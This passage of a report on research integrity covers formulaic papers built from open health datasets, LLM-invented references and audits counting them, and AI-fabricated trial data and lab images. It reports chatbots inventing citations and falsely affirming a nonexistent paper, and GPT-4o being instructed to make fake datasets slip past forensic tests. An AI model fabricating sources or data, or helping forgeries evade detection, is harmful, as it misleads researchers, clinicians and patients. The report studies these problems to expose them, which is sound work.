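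Suchak and colleagues checked whether 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts, used all the available years of survey data. Four did and ten did not. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave years out, for instance if the survey measured an important control variable only in some years. The ten papers include no explanation for the years they left out, and readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose the years before or after seeing the results.

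Different authors also publish the same analysis. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as at least one other. Six papers in one year linked an "oxidative balance score" to chronic kidney disease. The annual number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In 67 cases, the duplicates appeared in the same journal, which suggests that some editors did not check what their journal had already published.

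Much of this evidence comes from one group at the University of Surrey, and Matt Spick is an author of every paper behind the counts above. But others have seen the surge too. Mainous reports that Frontiers journals received 56 NHANES submissions in January 2023 and 286 in November 2024, and NCHS itself describes the rise as exponential.

### Nine datasets above the forecast

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. They chose 36 health and biomedical datasets and counted the articles that mentioned each one in the title or abstract. They fitted a standard forecasting model to the counts for 2014–2022, before LLMs were likely to have had much effect, and projected it to 2025. They flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. They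 dropped five datasets, four because they had too few papers and one because it had opened too recently.

Nine of the remaining 31 datasets stood out for growth in the number of papers using them, which rose from a combined 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The model predicted about 11,400 for 2025, already a considerable increase, so the excess was 11,577 papers.

| Dataset | What it holds | 2025 papers as a multiple of 2022 | Word that spread most in titles (share of titles, 2022 to 2025) |
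|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US death records and other health statistics | 17.4 | "trends" (20% to 69%) |
| TriNetX | Patient records from hospitals | 8.0 | "TriNetX" (4% to 22%) |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6 | "FAERS" (26% to 55%) |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 | "causal" (17% to 31%) |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 | "analysis" (21% to 42%) |
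| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 | "CHARLS" (9% to 29%) |
| NHANES | US health and nutrition survey | 2.4 | "NHANES" (22% to 43%) |
| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from UK volunteers | 2.3 | "risk" (29% to 33%) |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3 | "MIMIC-IV" (8% to 29%) |

For comparison, the median dataset grew by a factor of 1.2, and the number of papers mentioning "genomics", the researchers' control, grew by a factor of 1.4. No word's frequency in the genomics titles rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

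### What an excess can and cannot establish

The break in trend is real for most of these datasets. Nine of the 31 datasets exceeded their intervals, when about one would be expected to do so by chance. Each forecast rests on only nine yearly counts, though, so the figure of 11,577 is less exact than it looks. Some of the growth could also come from authors naming the dataset more often. They now do so more often in titles, and if they also do so more often in abstracts, the search will find papers it would once have missed. This might explain part of a doubling, but it is very unlikely to explain a 17-fold increase.

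The case is weakest for UK Biobank. The titles of papers that use it changed only slightly more than those in the control group, and Spick and colleagues acknowledge that it released new data over the period, which is a good reason for more papers.

The cause of the excess is harder to identify. LLMs became available to everyone at once, so if they were the whole explanation, papers using most datasets should have surged, and most did not. The surges also began at different times. NHANES, FinnGen and Global Burden of Disease papers broke from their trends in 2023, FAERS papers did so in 2024, and the largest jumps for CDC WONDER and TriNetX came in 2025. This looks more like authors discovering a workable template for one dataset after another, with LLMs speeding up the writing. Most of the CDC WONDER papers, for example, used the same software and the same sequence of steps.

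Paper mills could have spread these templates, but so could a tutorial or a colleague. Spick and colleagues say it is hard to tell from outside whether papers come from a mill or from many individuals using LLMs on their own. Authors in China accounted for most of the overall growth, but the growth in CDC WONDER papers came largely from Pakistan and the growth in TriNetX papers largely from the United States. Many of the US TriNetX papers came from medical schools and were aimed at conferences. Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026) questions whether TriNetX authors had the full access to the data that many journals require them to declare.

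The excess over the forecast is about half of the 2025 papers that used the nine datasets. The share of worthless papers may be different, because some of the extra papers will be sound and the forecast total will also contain formulaic papers. Even a perfect estimate of the excess would not show which papers are bad.

### Drug-safety reports

FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System, is especially important because regulators act on this kind of data. Trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale. Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025) note in *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis* that analyses of such reports can lead to urgent safety notices or a drug's withdrawal. According to *Exploring the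 complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, they may be the main or only evidence for some rare reactions.

The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction appears unusually often among the reports for one drug. Suppose FAERS has 1,000 reports about a drug and 30 of them (3%) mention a rash, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs. That is six times the share for other drugs, which counts as a signal worth investigating. The drug might cause rashes, but doctors might also prescribe it mainly to people with skin disease, or a news story might have prompted patients to report rashes. The reports also cannot show how common the rash is, because reporting is voluntary and FAERS does not count everyone who took the drug.

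The method suits a template well, since an author can swap in a different drug or reaction. FAERS papers with last-named authors in China rose from 102 in 2022 to 843 in 2025. Such papers sometimes omit details that would help readers judge them. According to a commentary, *Pemphigoid associated with quinolone antibiotics*, a FAERS study of a blistering skin disease, did not fully report how the researchers handled duplicate reports, which drugs they used for comparison and whether they corrected for multiple tests.

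Spick and colleagues warn that misleading papers could cause needless alarm about a drug or play down a real risk, but they do not trace any regulatory decision to such a paper. A regulator can analyse the reports itself, so the danger is probably greater for doctors and patients who find a paper through a search and mistake a signal for proof.

### Restrictions and their cost

In 2025, after the journal *Science* reported on the surge in NHANES papers, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers restricted them. Ide and Nakayama (2026) write in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES. Authors must add either data from their own institutions or experiments that test the result. Frontiers had published 22% of the papers in Suchak and colleagues' sample and 29% of the redundant ones. At *PLOS ONE*, the rejection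 rate for NHANES papers rose from 40% to 94%.

PLOS describes its policy more mildly in its statement, calling rigorous studies of public databases important for generating hypotheses and saying that editors will apply common standards on the research question and the age of the data. Some researchers who use public data support the restrictions. Rumi Chunara of New York University called them reasonable, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

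Ide and Nakayama are less sure, arguing that heavy use of a dataset can be a sign of its quality and that a 94% rejection rate may shut out early exploratory work. They also warn against mistaking a lack of expertise for bad intent, which could discourage researchers who are new to a field. Their objection has some merit, because a correlation in a survey is often a sensible place to start. But exploration is useful only if readers know how many analyses the author tried, and formulaic papers leave this out. The demand for extra data also puts researchers with only a laptop at a disadvantage. Open data were especially valuable to them, and they cannot supply their own patients' records as a well-funded hospital can.

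The *Journal of Global Health* instead requires disclosure. *Journal of Global Health's guidelines for reporting analyses* sets out what authors who use open datasets must declare, in response to duplicate papers, false positives and undisclosed AI use. This allows honest authors to keep publishing such analyses, though dishonest authors can make false declarations.

Data owners could also control access. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, favour the approach of UK Biobank, where researchers apply with a stated aim, pay a fee and quote their application number in every paper. Because the aim is published, others can check whether the researchers changed their question. The three audited 321 UK Biobank papers on topics popular with formulaic authors and found that 25% had departed substantially from their stated aims and 7% had no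 valid application number. The share with substantial departures rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. The sample was deliberately drawn from suspect topics, so these rates do not apply to UK Biobank research in general.

The list of nine datasets gives another reason to doubt that requiring applications is enough. CHARLS and MIMIC both require researchers to apply or obtain credentials, yet papers using them more than doubled. UK Biobank and FinnGen also require applications, but they publish summary genetic results that anyone can use, and Spick and colleagues say the formulaic papers typically relied on these summary results.

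NHANES is likely to stay open. NCHS points out that a 2018 law requires federal agencies to make their data public by default, and says that those who conduct and publish the analyses are responsible for them. Lumbard and Routledge (2025) argue in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* that openness is a frontline defence against fraud. They are right about invented results, which are much easier to expose when anyone can rerun the analysis. But rerunning a formulaic paper's regression will usually give the same answer.

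Byrne and Stender (2025) predict in *More science friction for less science fiction* that restricting one dataset may also send authors to another. Spick and colleagues suggest a more radical remedy that would cover all open datasets. Since anyone can now compute a simple association from an open dataset in minutes, journals could treat such results as already available online and stop publishing them as papers.

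## References to papers that do not exist

Citing a paper that does not exist is plainly an error, whereas editors can disagree about whether a formulaic analysis deserves publication. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported on an article about bowel surgery in a Springer Nature journal. A librarian had looked up its 14 references and found that 12 did not exist. The author called the list a mistake and sent a second one, which contained more nonexistent works, and then a third with real ones.

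Two large audits published in May 2026 estimated how common references to nonexistent papers have become. For the same archive of medical papers, one audit's rate is about 18 times as high as the other's. Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check.

### Why language models invent references

When somebody asks an LLM for a study of a particular drug, the model writes the reference as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It produces a title that sounds like such a study, surnames common in the field and a journal that publishes similar work. Each part can be realistic, but nothing in the process requires the combination to exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an example that they could not find in any major database, from a paper at the AI conference NeurIPS: "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection",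 by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some invention follows from the statistics of training, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Suppose the list to sort is half true statements and half random errors. For a model that has only learned to imitate text, they prove that

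*share of output that is wrong* ≥ 2 × *share of the list sorted wrongly* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and *δ*, which is usually small at this stage of training, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For references, *V*/*E* is close to zero because there are far more plausible false ones than real ones. A model that would sort 10% of the list wrongly will therefore get at least about 20% of its output wrong.

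Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a paper's volume and page numbers from its title, so the model has to have learned them from the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. References probably behave similarly, since a famous paper appears in thousands of bibliographies and an obscure one in very few. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training data. This is a problem for specialised medical questions, which often depend on obscure papers.

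Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think adding a few special tests for invented facts would not be enough.

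Measured rates of invention vary widely. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for reference lists in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 references from the answers. About half had no matching title in any source they searched. The unmatched share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent, with GPT-5 at 51%. It also rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, a year from which the models had seen few or no papers in training.

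These rates are much higher than authors would normally encounter. The researchers demanded 10, 20 or 30 references, which makes a model more likely to invent some, and the models all date from December 2024 to September 2025. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked for evidence on 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references. Only 7% were fabricated, but just 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error, found in 37% of the references, was a wrong PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper.

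### What search access changes

A chatbot with access to a search engine can look up papers instead of relying on what it learned in training. How much this helps depends on which part of the system writes the reference. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design for academic search tools that makes invention almost impossible:

1. The database gives every passage of text an identifier.
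2. The model answers the question from the passages that the search retrieved, and cites them by identifier only.
3. Ordinary software checks that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage.
4. The software replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database.

The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it cannot make one up. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a small comparison of AI systems on questions about a children's operation, is consistent with this. Reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but found that DeepSeek had fabricated 13 of its 39.

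General chatbots search the open web and usually write the references themselves. Xu and colleagues found that turning on search, together with step-by-step reasoning, did not consistently reduce invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems that could search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed, but some may have, because the archive is incomplete.

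More searching did not always help either. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that searched once. A Google agent accounted for most of these, inventing 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A working link shows that a page exists, but someone still has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

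### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented references that authors had failed to remove, which tests of chatbots cannot count. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers posted or published since 2020. The papers came from three preprint servers and a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central.

They searched for each title in two large open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They allowed for small spelling differences and missing subtitles, and left out references without titles (*Supplementary Information*). The first search matched 95.1% of the references. They then used an LLM to remove citations of news stories and other non-academic sources and to correct titles the software had extracted badly, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched for the remaining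 titles in Google Scholar.

Some references had always failed to match, because of typing errors or because the indexes did not cover the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess over it. If a server's papers contained a million references a month and the unmatched share rose from 0.5% to 0.8%, the estimate would be 3,000 invented references that month. The actual calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals authors cite. This method estimates the total without identifying which unmatched references are invented.

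| Source | Main subjects | References audited | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, life sciences | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

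Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four sources for all of 2025, projecting the last months of the year from a fitted growth curve. PubMed Central has a low rate of invented references but contributes nearly two thirds of the August total because its papers contain so many references. Its monthly count is evidently scaled up from the 10% sample.

The estimate depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors had begun citing more works that the indexes do not cover, the method would count some of those as invented. But the excess is larger where authors appear to use LLMs more, both across arXiv's subfields (a correlation of 0.44) and across individual papers. Zhao and colleagues consider their total conservative because they accepted near matches as real.

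Most of the affected papers have largely genuine reference lists, so these numbers do not come from a few authors who invented whole bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. This is what one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions and did not look up every one.

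Less experienced authors were more likely to cite invented works. On arXiv, the last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Invented references tend to give undeserved credit to established researchers. When the author named in an invented reference was a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications than the authors named in genuine references.

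Researchers who are falsely cited seldom find out. Sarah S. Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, found out because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars who had been falsely cited in an article the journal had retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references got past arXiv's moderators. In August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in manuscripts the moderators rejected were invented, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators were not checking references, so invented references probably tend to occur in manuscripts with other faults. But an estimated 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

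Journals did little better. The researchers checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This estimate reflects how often authors, reviewers and editors corrected papers before publication. It excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it does not measure what share of bad manuscripts journals stopped.

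### An audit of PubMed identifiers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. It covered PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports totals of 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier.

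Topaz's team checked only these 97.1 million references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, an automated system compared each reference with the paper its identifier belonged to. If the two differed, and filters had ruled out harmless causes such as an abbreviated title, the system searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the reference. It classed the reference as fabricated only if none of them listed it. It counted a real paper with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

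The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The first number is larger because some papers have several.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

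The widely reported twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers between 2023 and the end of 2025. The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. These rates must count affected papers rather than fabricated references, because the whole audit averaged 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000.

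As in Zhao's audit, most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references (2,564 of the 2,810, or 91%). But a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 references that the team could check, all tailored to its narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Two authors had written 11 papers in the same surgical journal with a total of 15 fabricated references, which suggested a paper mill. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

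The system's precision was 91%, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated really were. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) says the team validated its approach on 500 records. It also prints the total as 4,406, but this looks like a slip, since a co-author's university gives 4,046. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but complained that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

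### Why the rates differ so much

Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, which puts their rate for early 2026 at about 0.015% (56.9 in roughly 393,000 references). Zhao's rate for PubMed Central is 0.27%.

Topaz included only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably explains most of this. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the sample only if it had a real paper's identifier, because an LLM had supplied one or software at the publisher or the archive had matched it to a similar title. Most invented references would presumably have no identifier, and the team excluded all 28.5 million references without one. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article made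 much the same point, giving the example of a materials science paper with nine invented references that the audit could not have covered.

Both audits could be right if about 1.1% of the excluded references, those without identifiers, were invented. This estimate follows from three figures: about 23% of references had no identifier, 0.27% of all references were invented, and 0.015% of those with identifiers were invented. A rate of 1.1% is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found a higher rate for SSRN as a whole, but neither team measured it. The estimate is also rough, because Zhao's denominator leaves out references without titles and those to non-academic sources.

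The remaining difference comes from what each team counted. Topaz's team classified references individually and counted one only if it was missing from four databases. Zhao and colleagues counted a statistical excess, which may include some real but poorly indexed works. Topaz's total is therefore best read as a minimum, based on cases that others can check. Zhao's total is less certain but a better guide to the size of the problem. Even on Zhao's figures, only about one in 370 references in PubMed Central was invented.

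Both teams date the steepest rise to mid-2024, but they explain it differently. Topaz's team point to the delay between submission and publication, which meant that papers written with the first widely available chatbots took until then to appear. But preprints appear almost immediately, and Zhao and colleagues found the same timing on preprint servers. They suggest instead that authors began using AI tools that searched for literature and compiled references automatically. Their explanation fits the preprints better, though the publication delay may have added to the rise in journals.

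### Counts at AI conferences

Computer science conferences also publish invented references, even though computer scientists should know better than most people that LLMs produce them. The proceedings are easy to study because most of the papers and many of the works they cite are freely available. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 contained fabricated citations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined three leading conferences on language technology, and Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked at computing education.

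| Conferences | Papers with at least one such reference | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 20 of 7,236 (0.28%) | Sakai and colleagues |
| The same three, 2025 | 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) | Sakai and colleagues |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | 0.89% on average | Xu and colleagues |
| The same eight, 2025 | 1.61% | Xu and colleagues |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% | Denny and colleagues |

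The percentages are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues' 739 invalid references include 136 that cite real works with badly wrong details. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a language-technology conference, so they will have missed others. Denny and colleagues counted only references with clear evidence of false information, such as an impossible page range. They found 17 at the 2026 symposium, up from three the year before.

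Xu's figures for earlier years also show that untraceable references existed before chatbots. A 2022 security paper cited a 2021 conference paper that the researchers confirmed is not in the proceedings. Some untraceable references may be to internal reports that outsiders cannot obtain. The sharp rise in 2025 is therefore better evidence of AI use than any single bad reference.

Reviewers can easily miss fabricated references. About two thirds of the affected papers in Sakai's study had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of sound ones. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 77% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in reference data without checking it. The people who chose to answer may not be typical, but the reviewers' answer is believable because checking references takes a lot of work. Sixteen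 research assistants took about a month to check the 2,530 references that Xu's software had flagged.

### How invented works get into Google Scholar

An author who doubts a reference may search for it in Google Scholar and find it there. Google Scholar extracts the reference lists from the papers it collects and tries to match each reference to a document it already holds. When it cannot find the document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. Tay explains that these entries are labelled "[CITATION]" and usually have no link or abstract, but do include a count of the works that cite them.

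Such entries have good uses, such as giving an author credit for citations to a book that exists only in print. But the software cannot distinguish a real work that is missing from the web from one that never existed. Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers cite a work before creating an entry, though Google has not confirmed this. Other authors can then find the entry and cite the work, which raises the work's citation count and makes it look more credible.

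Tay traced a nonexistent paper on education that had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have made the original error, but those dates came from poor-quality journals and may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the paper, it said the paper existed and gave as evidence the web page of another article that cited it. Search access made the mistake more convincing because it let the chatbot offer a source.

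Sakai and colleagues found a similar entry for an invented 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the ACL conference. More than one paper has cited it. They conclude that a reference to a nonexistent paper does not prove that the citing author used AI, since the author could have copied it from Google Scholar or imported it with reference software. Han, Manoharan and colleagues report the same problem in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, a study of more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects. They found 69 papers with at least one reference they could not verify, and some of the untraceable works appeared in scholarly search results only because other papers had cited them.

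Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024 in all four of their sources. They accepted a title as real if at least three records in Google Scholar cited it. An invented work cited that often will pass the test, so audits of this kind may miss more invented works over time. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex appear to avoid the problem by showing only references that they can match to a work in their index, but their software can still count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

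### False references and false findings

A nonexistent reference does not necessarily make a paper's results wrong. If the hospital team in the sepsis example really treated 200 patients, an invented citation in the introduction does not change how many survived. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that do not.

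Hosseini and Resnik draw that distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. A citation can serve as data, for example in a review whose conclusions rest on the studies it cites. Topaz largely agrees, and favours correction when invented references are incidental and retraction when they are central. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for the whole paper.

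The objection is sound for most reports of experiments but weakest for reviews, which Topaz's team found were the most affected. An invented reference is also a reason to look harder at the rest of the paper. Han and colleagues point out that references are among the easiest parts of a paper to verify, so authors who did not check them may have neglected harder tasks too. The higher rate of invented references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected supports this, though it does not show that any particular paper's results are wrong.

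Hosseini's other criticism is that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". Miscitation, in which the cited work is real but does not support the claim, may do more damage. Suppose an LLM cites a genuine trial of the sepsis drug as evidence that it saves lives, when the trial measured only blood pressure. Software can confirm in a second that the trial exists, but to find the error, somebody has to get the paper, find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to compare it with the claim.

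Zhao and colleagues also describe miscitation as more prevalent and harder to detect, but neither audit measured it. The *Lancet* letter cites earlier reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained errors. Some of those errors will be trivial, such as a wrong year, so the figure is not a rate of miscitation, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed 0.27%. Human authors also miscite, and Tay cites an estimate from 2003 that only about 20% of authors had read the original of a paper they cited.

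Better search tools could make the imbalance larger. A system that inserts references from a database can stop inventing papers and still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support. A decline in nonexistent references alone will therefore not show that authors are citing their evidence more accurately.

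## Invented data and images, and the checks that expose them

Readers can check in seconds whether a reference exists, but they cannot do the same for a patient or a tissue sample. Software can now generate a study's averages and images, along with the individual records behind them.

### Declared synthetic data

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from releasing patients' records. Researchers can instead use synthetic patients to teach students, or to test an analysis program while they wait for access to the real data. Both uses are legitimate because nobody claims that the patients are real.

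In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs imitate hospital records. They summarised 12 variables, including age, type of operation and length of stay, from 1,000 Japanese hospital records of hip fracture. They gave only these summaries to three LLMs and asked each to invent 1,000 patients with medically plausible relationships between the variables. They then used each synthetic dataset to build a formula to predict how well patients could manage everyday tasks at discharge, and tested it on the real patients.

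| Model | Average gap between real and synthetic means, in standard deviations | Largest gap between a real and a synthetic correlation | Variation in real patients' scores that the formula explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.027 | 0.71 | −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.001 | 0.26 | 15% |

A formula built from real records explained 26%. The negative figure means the predictions were worse than giving every patient the average score. The models reproduced the averages well because the prompt included them, but it did not specify how the variables were related. The GPT dataset included 44 patients with a combination of fracture and operation that none of the 1,000 real patients had. Each model produced only one dataset, so the results cannot be used to rank the models, but they suggest where to look for signs of invention.

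### A trial dataset made to order

An LLM that can run code needs only basic statistics to invent a trial with a chosen result. For the sepsis trial of 200 patients, the user asks for two groups of 100, with deaths at about 30% in one and 15% in the other. The LLM's program draws each patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements at random from realistic ranges, then randomly decides whether the patient dies, using the group's chosen death rate. If chance makes the difference between the groups too small to be statistically significant, the program can draw again. The table looks like real data because its rows vary unpredictably.

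Italian ophthalmologists showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in November 2023 that a language model could invent data for a clinical trial. They used GPT-4 with a data analysis tool, according to the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. The fictitious trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant.

A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, lists seven flaws in the file:

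- No values were missing.
- Some entries for patients' eyes were nonsensical duplicates.
- Some patients' names did not match their sex.
- Too many patients were 17 years old.
- Some of the operations, which were not emergencies, took place at weekends.
- A measure of eyesight took only five different values.
- The second and third digits of some measurements were unevenly distributed.

The correlations between variables looked broadly acceptable, though the blogger had no genuine dataset for comparison.

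Most of these flaws are easy to correct once somebody points them out. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forger who knows the checks can evade them. They had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for fictional eye trials and found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 tests (34%). They then gave it detailed instructions to avoid those signs and had it generate 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in the new set, and four datasets passed as authentic.

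At the usual 5% threshold, 304 tests on real data would produce about 15 false alarms, so the improved datasets as a group may have looked no worse than real ones. But Taloni and colleagues wrote their instructions with the same tests in mind, so an investigator using a test the forger had not anticipated might catch more of the fabrications.

### Gels and microscope images

Laboratory papers rely on pictures as well as numbers. A western blot, for instance, shows proteins as dark bands, and a darker band means more protein. Forgers used to copy or splice real blots, which left repeated patterns, but an image generator can draw a new blot.

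Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 published images of blots and of tumours grown in mice. Reversing an image's apparent result while keeping its look took 5 to 10 attempts on average. Then 24 researchers with PhDs tried to tell the forgeries from the originals. In an earlier test, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed students real and generated images of mouse kidney tissue. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* describes a third test, with microscope images of materials.

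| Test | Who judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue, 8 real and 8 generated images | 290 students who had never seen such images | 54.5% |
| The same images | 526 students with training in reading them | 69.3% |
| Blots and tumours, 52 real and 52 altered images | 24 researchers with PhDs | 50.5% |
| Microscope images of materials | 250 scientists | 40–51% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The trained students did better, but they were looking at images from a much older generator that had learned from only 3 or 15 real pictures, and they found the images based on 15 pictures harder to identify. Participants in Hartung's test also knew that some images were fake, which a peer reviewer would not know. But Luo and colleagues discarded failed forgeries, so their result applies only to images that a forger would choose to submit.

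Software did somewhat better than people in Luo's test. The best of three commercial detectors gave the forgery a higher score than the original in 79% of random pairs (an area under the curve of 0.79). The worst did so in 49%, about the same as guessing.

Even a detector that catches nearly every forgery can be useless for screening if it also flags too many genuine images. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, found that one free tool caught 96% of generated blots but cleared only 54% of real ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 submitted blots are fake. The tool would flag 96 of them along with more than 4,500 genuine blots, so only about one in 48 flagged blots would be fake.

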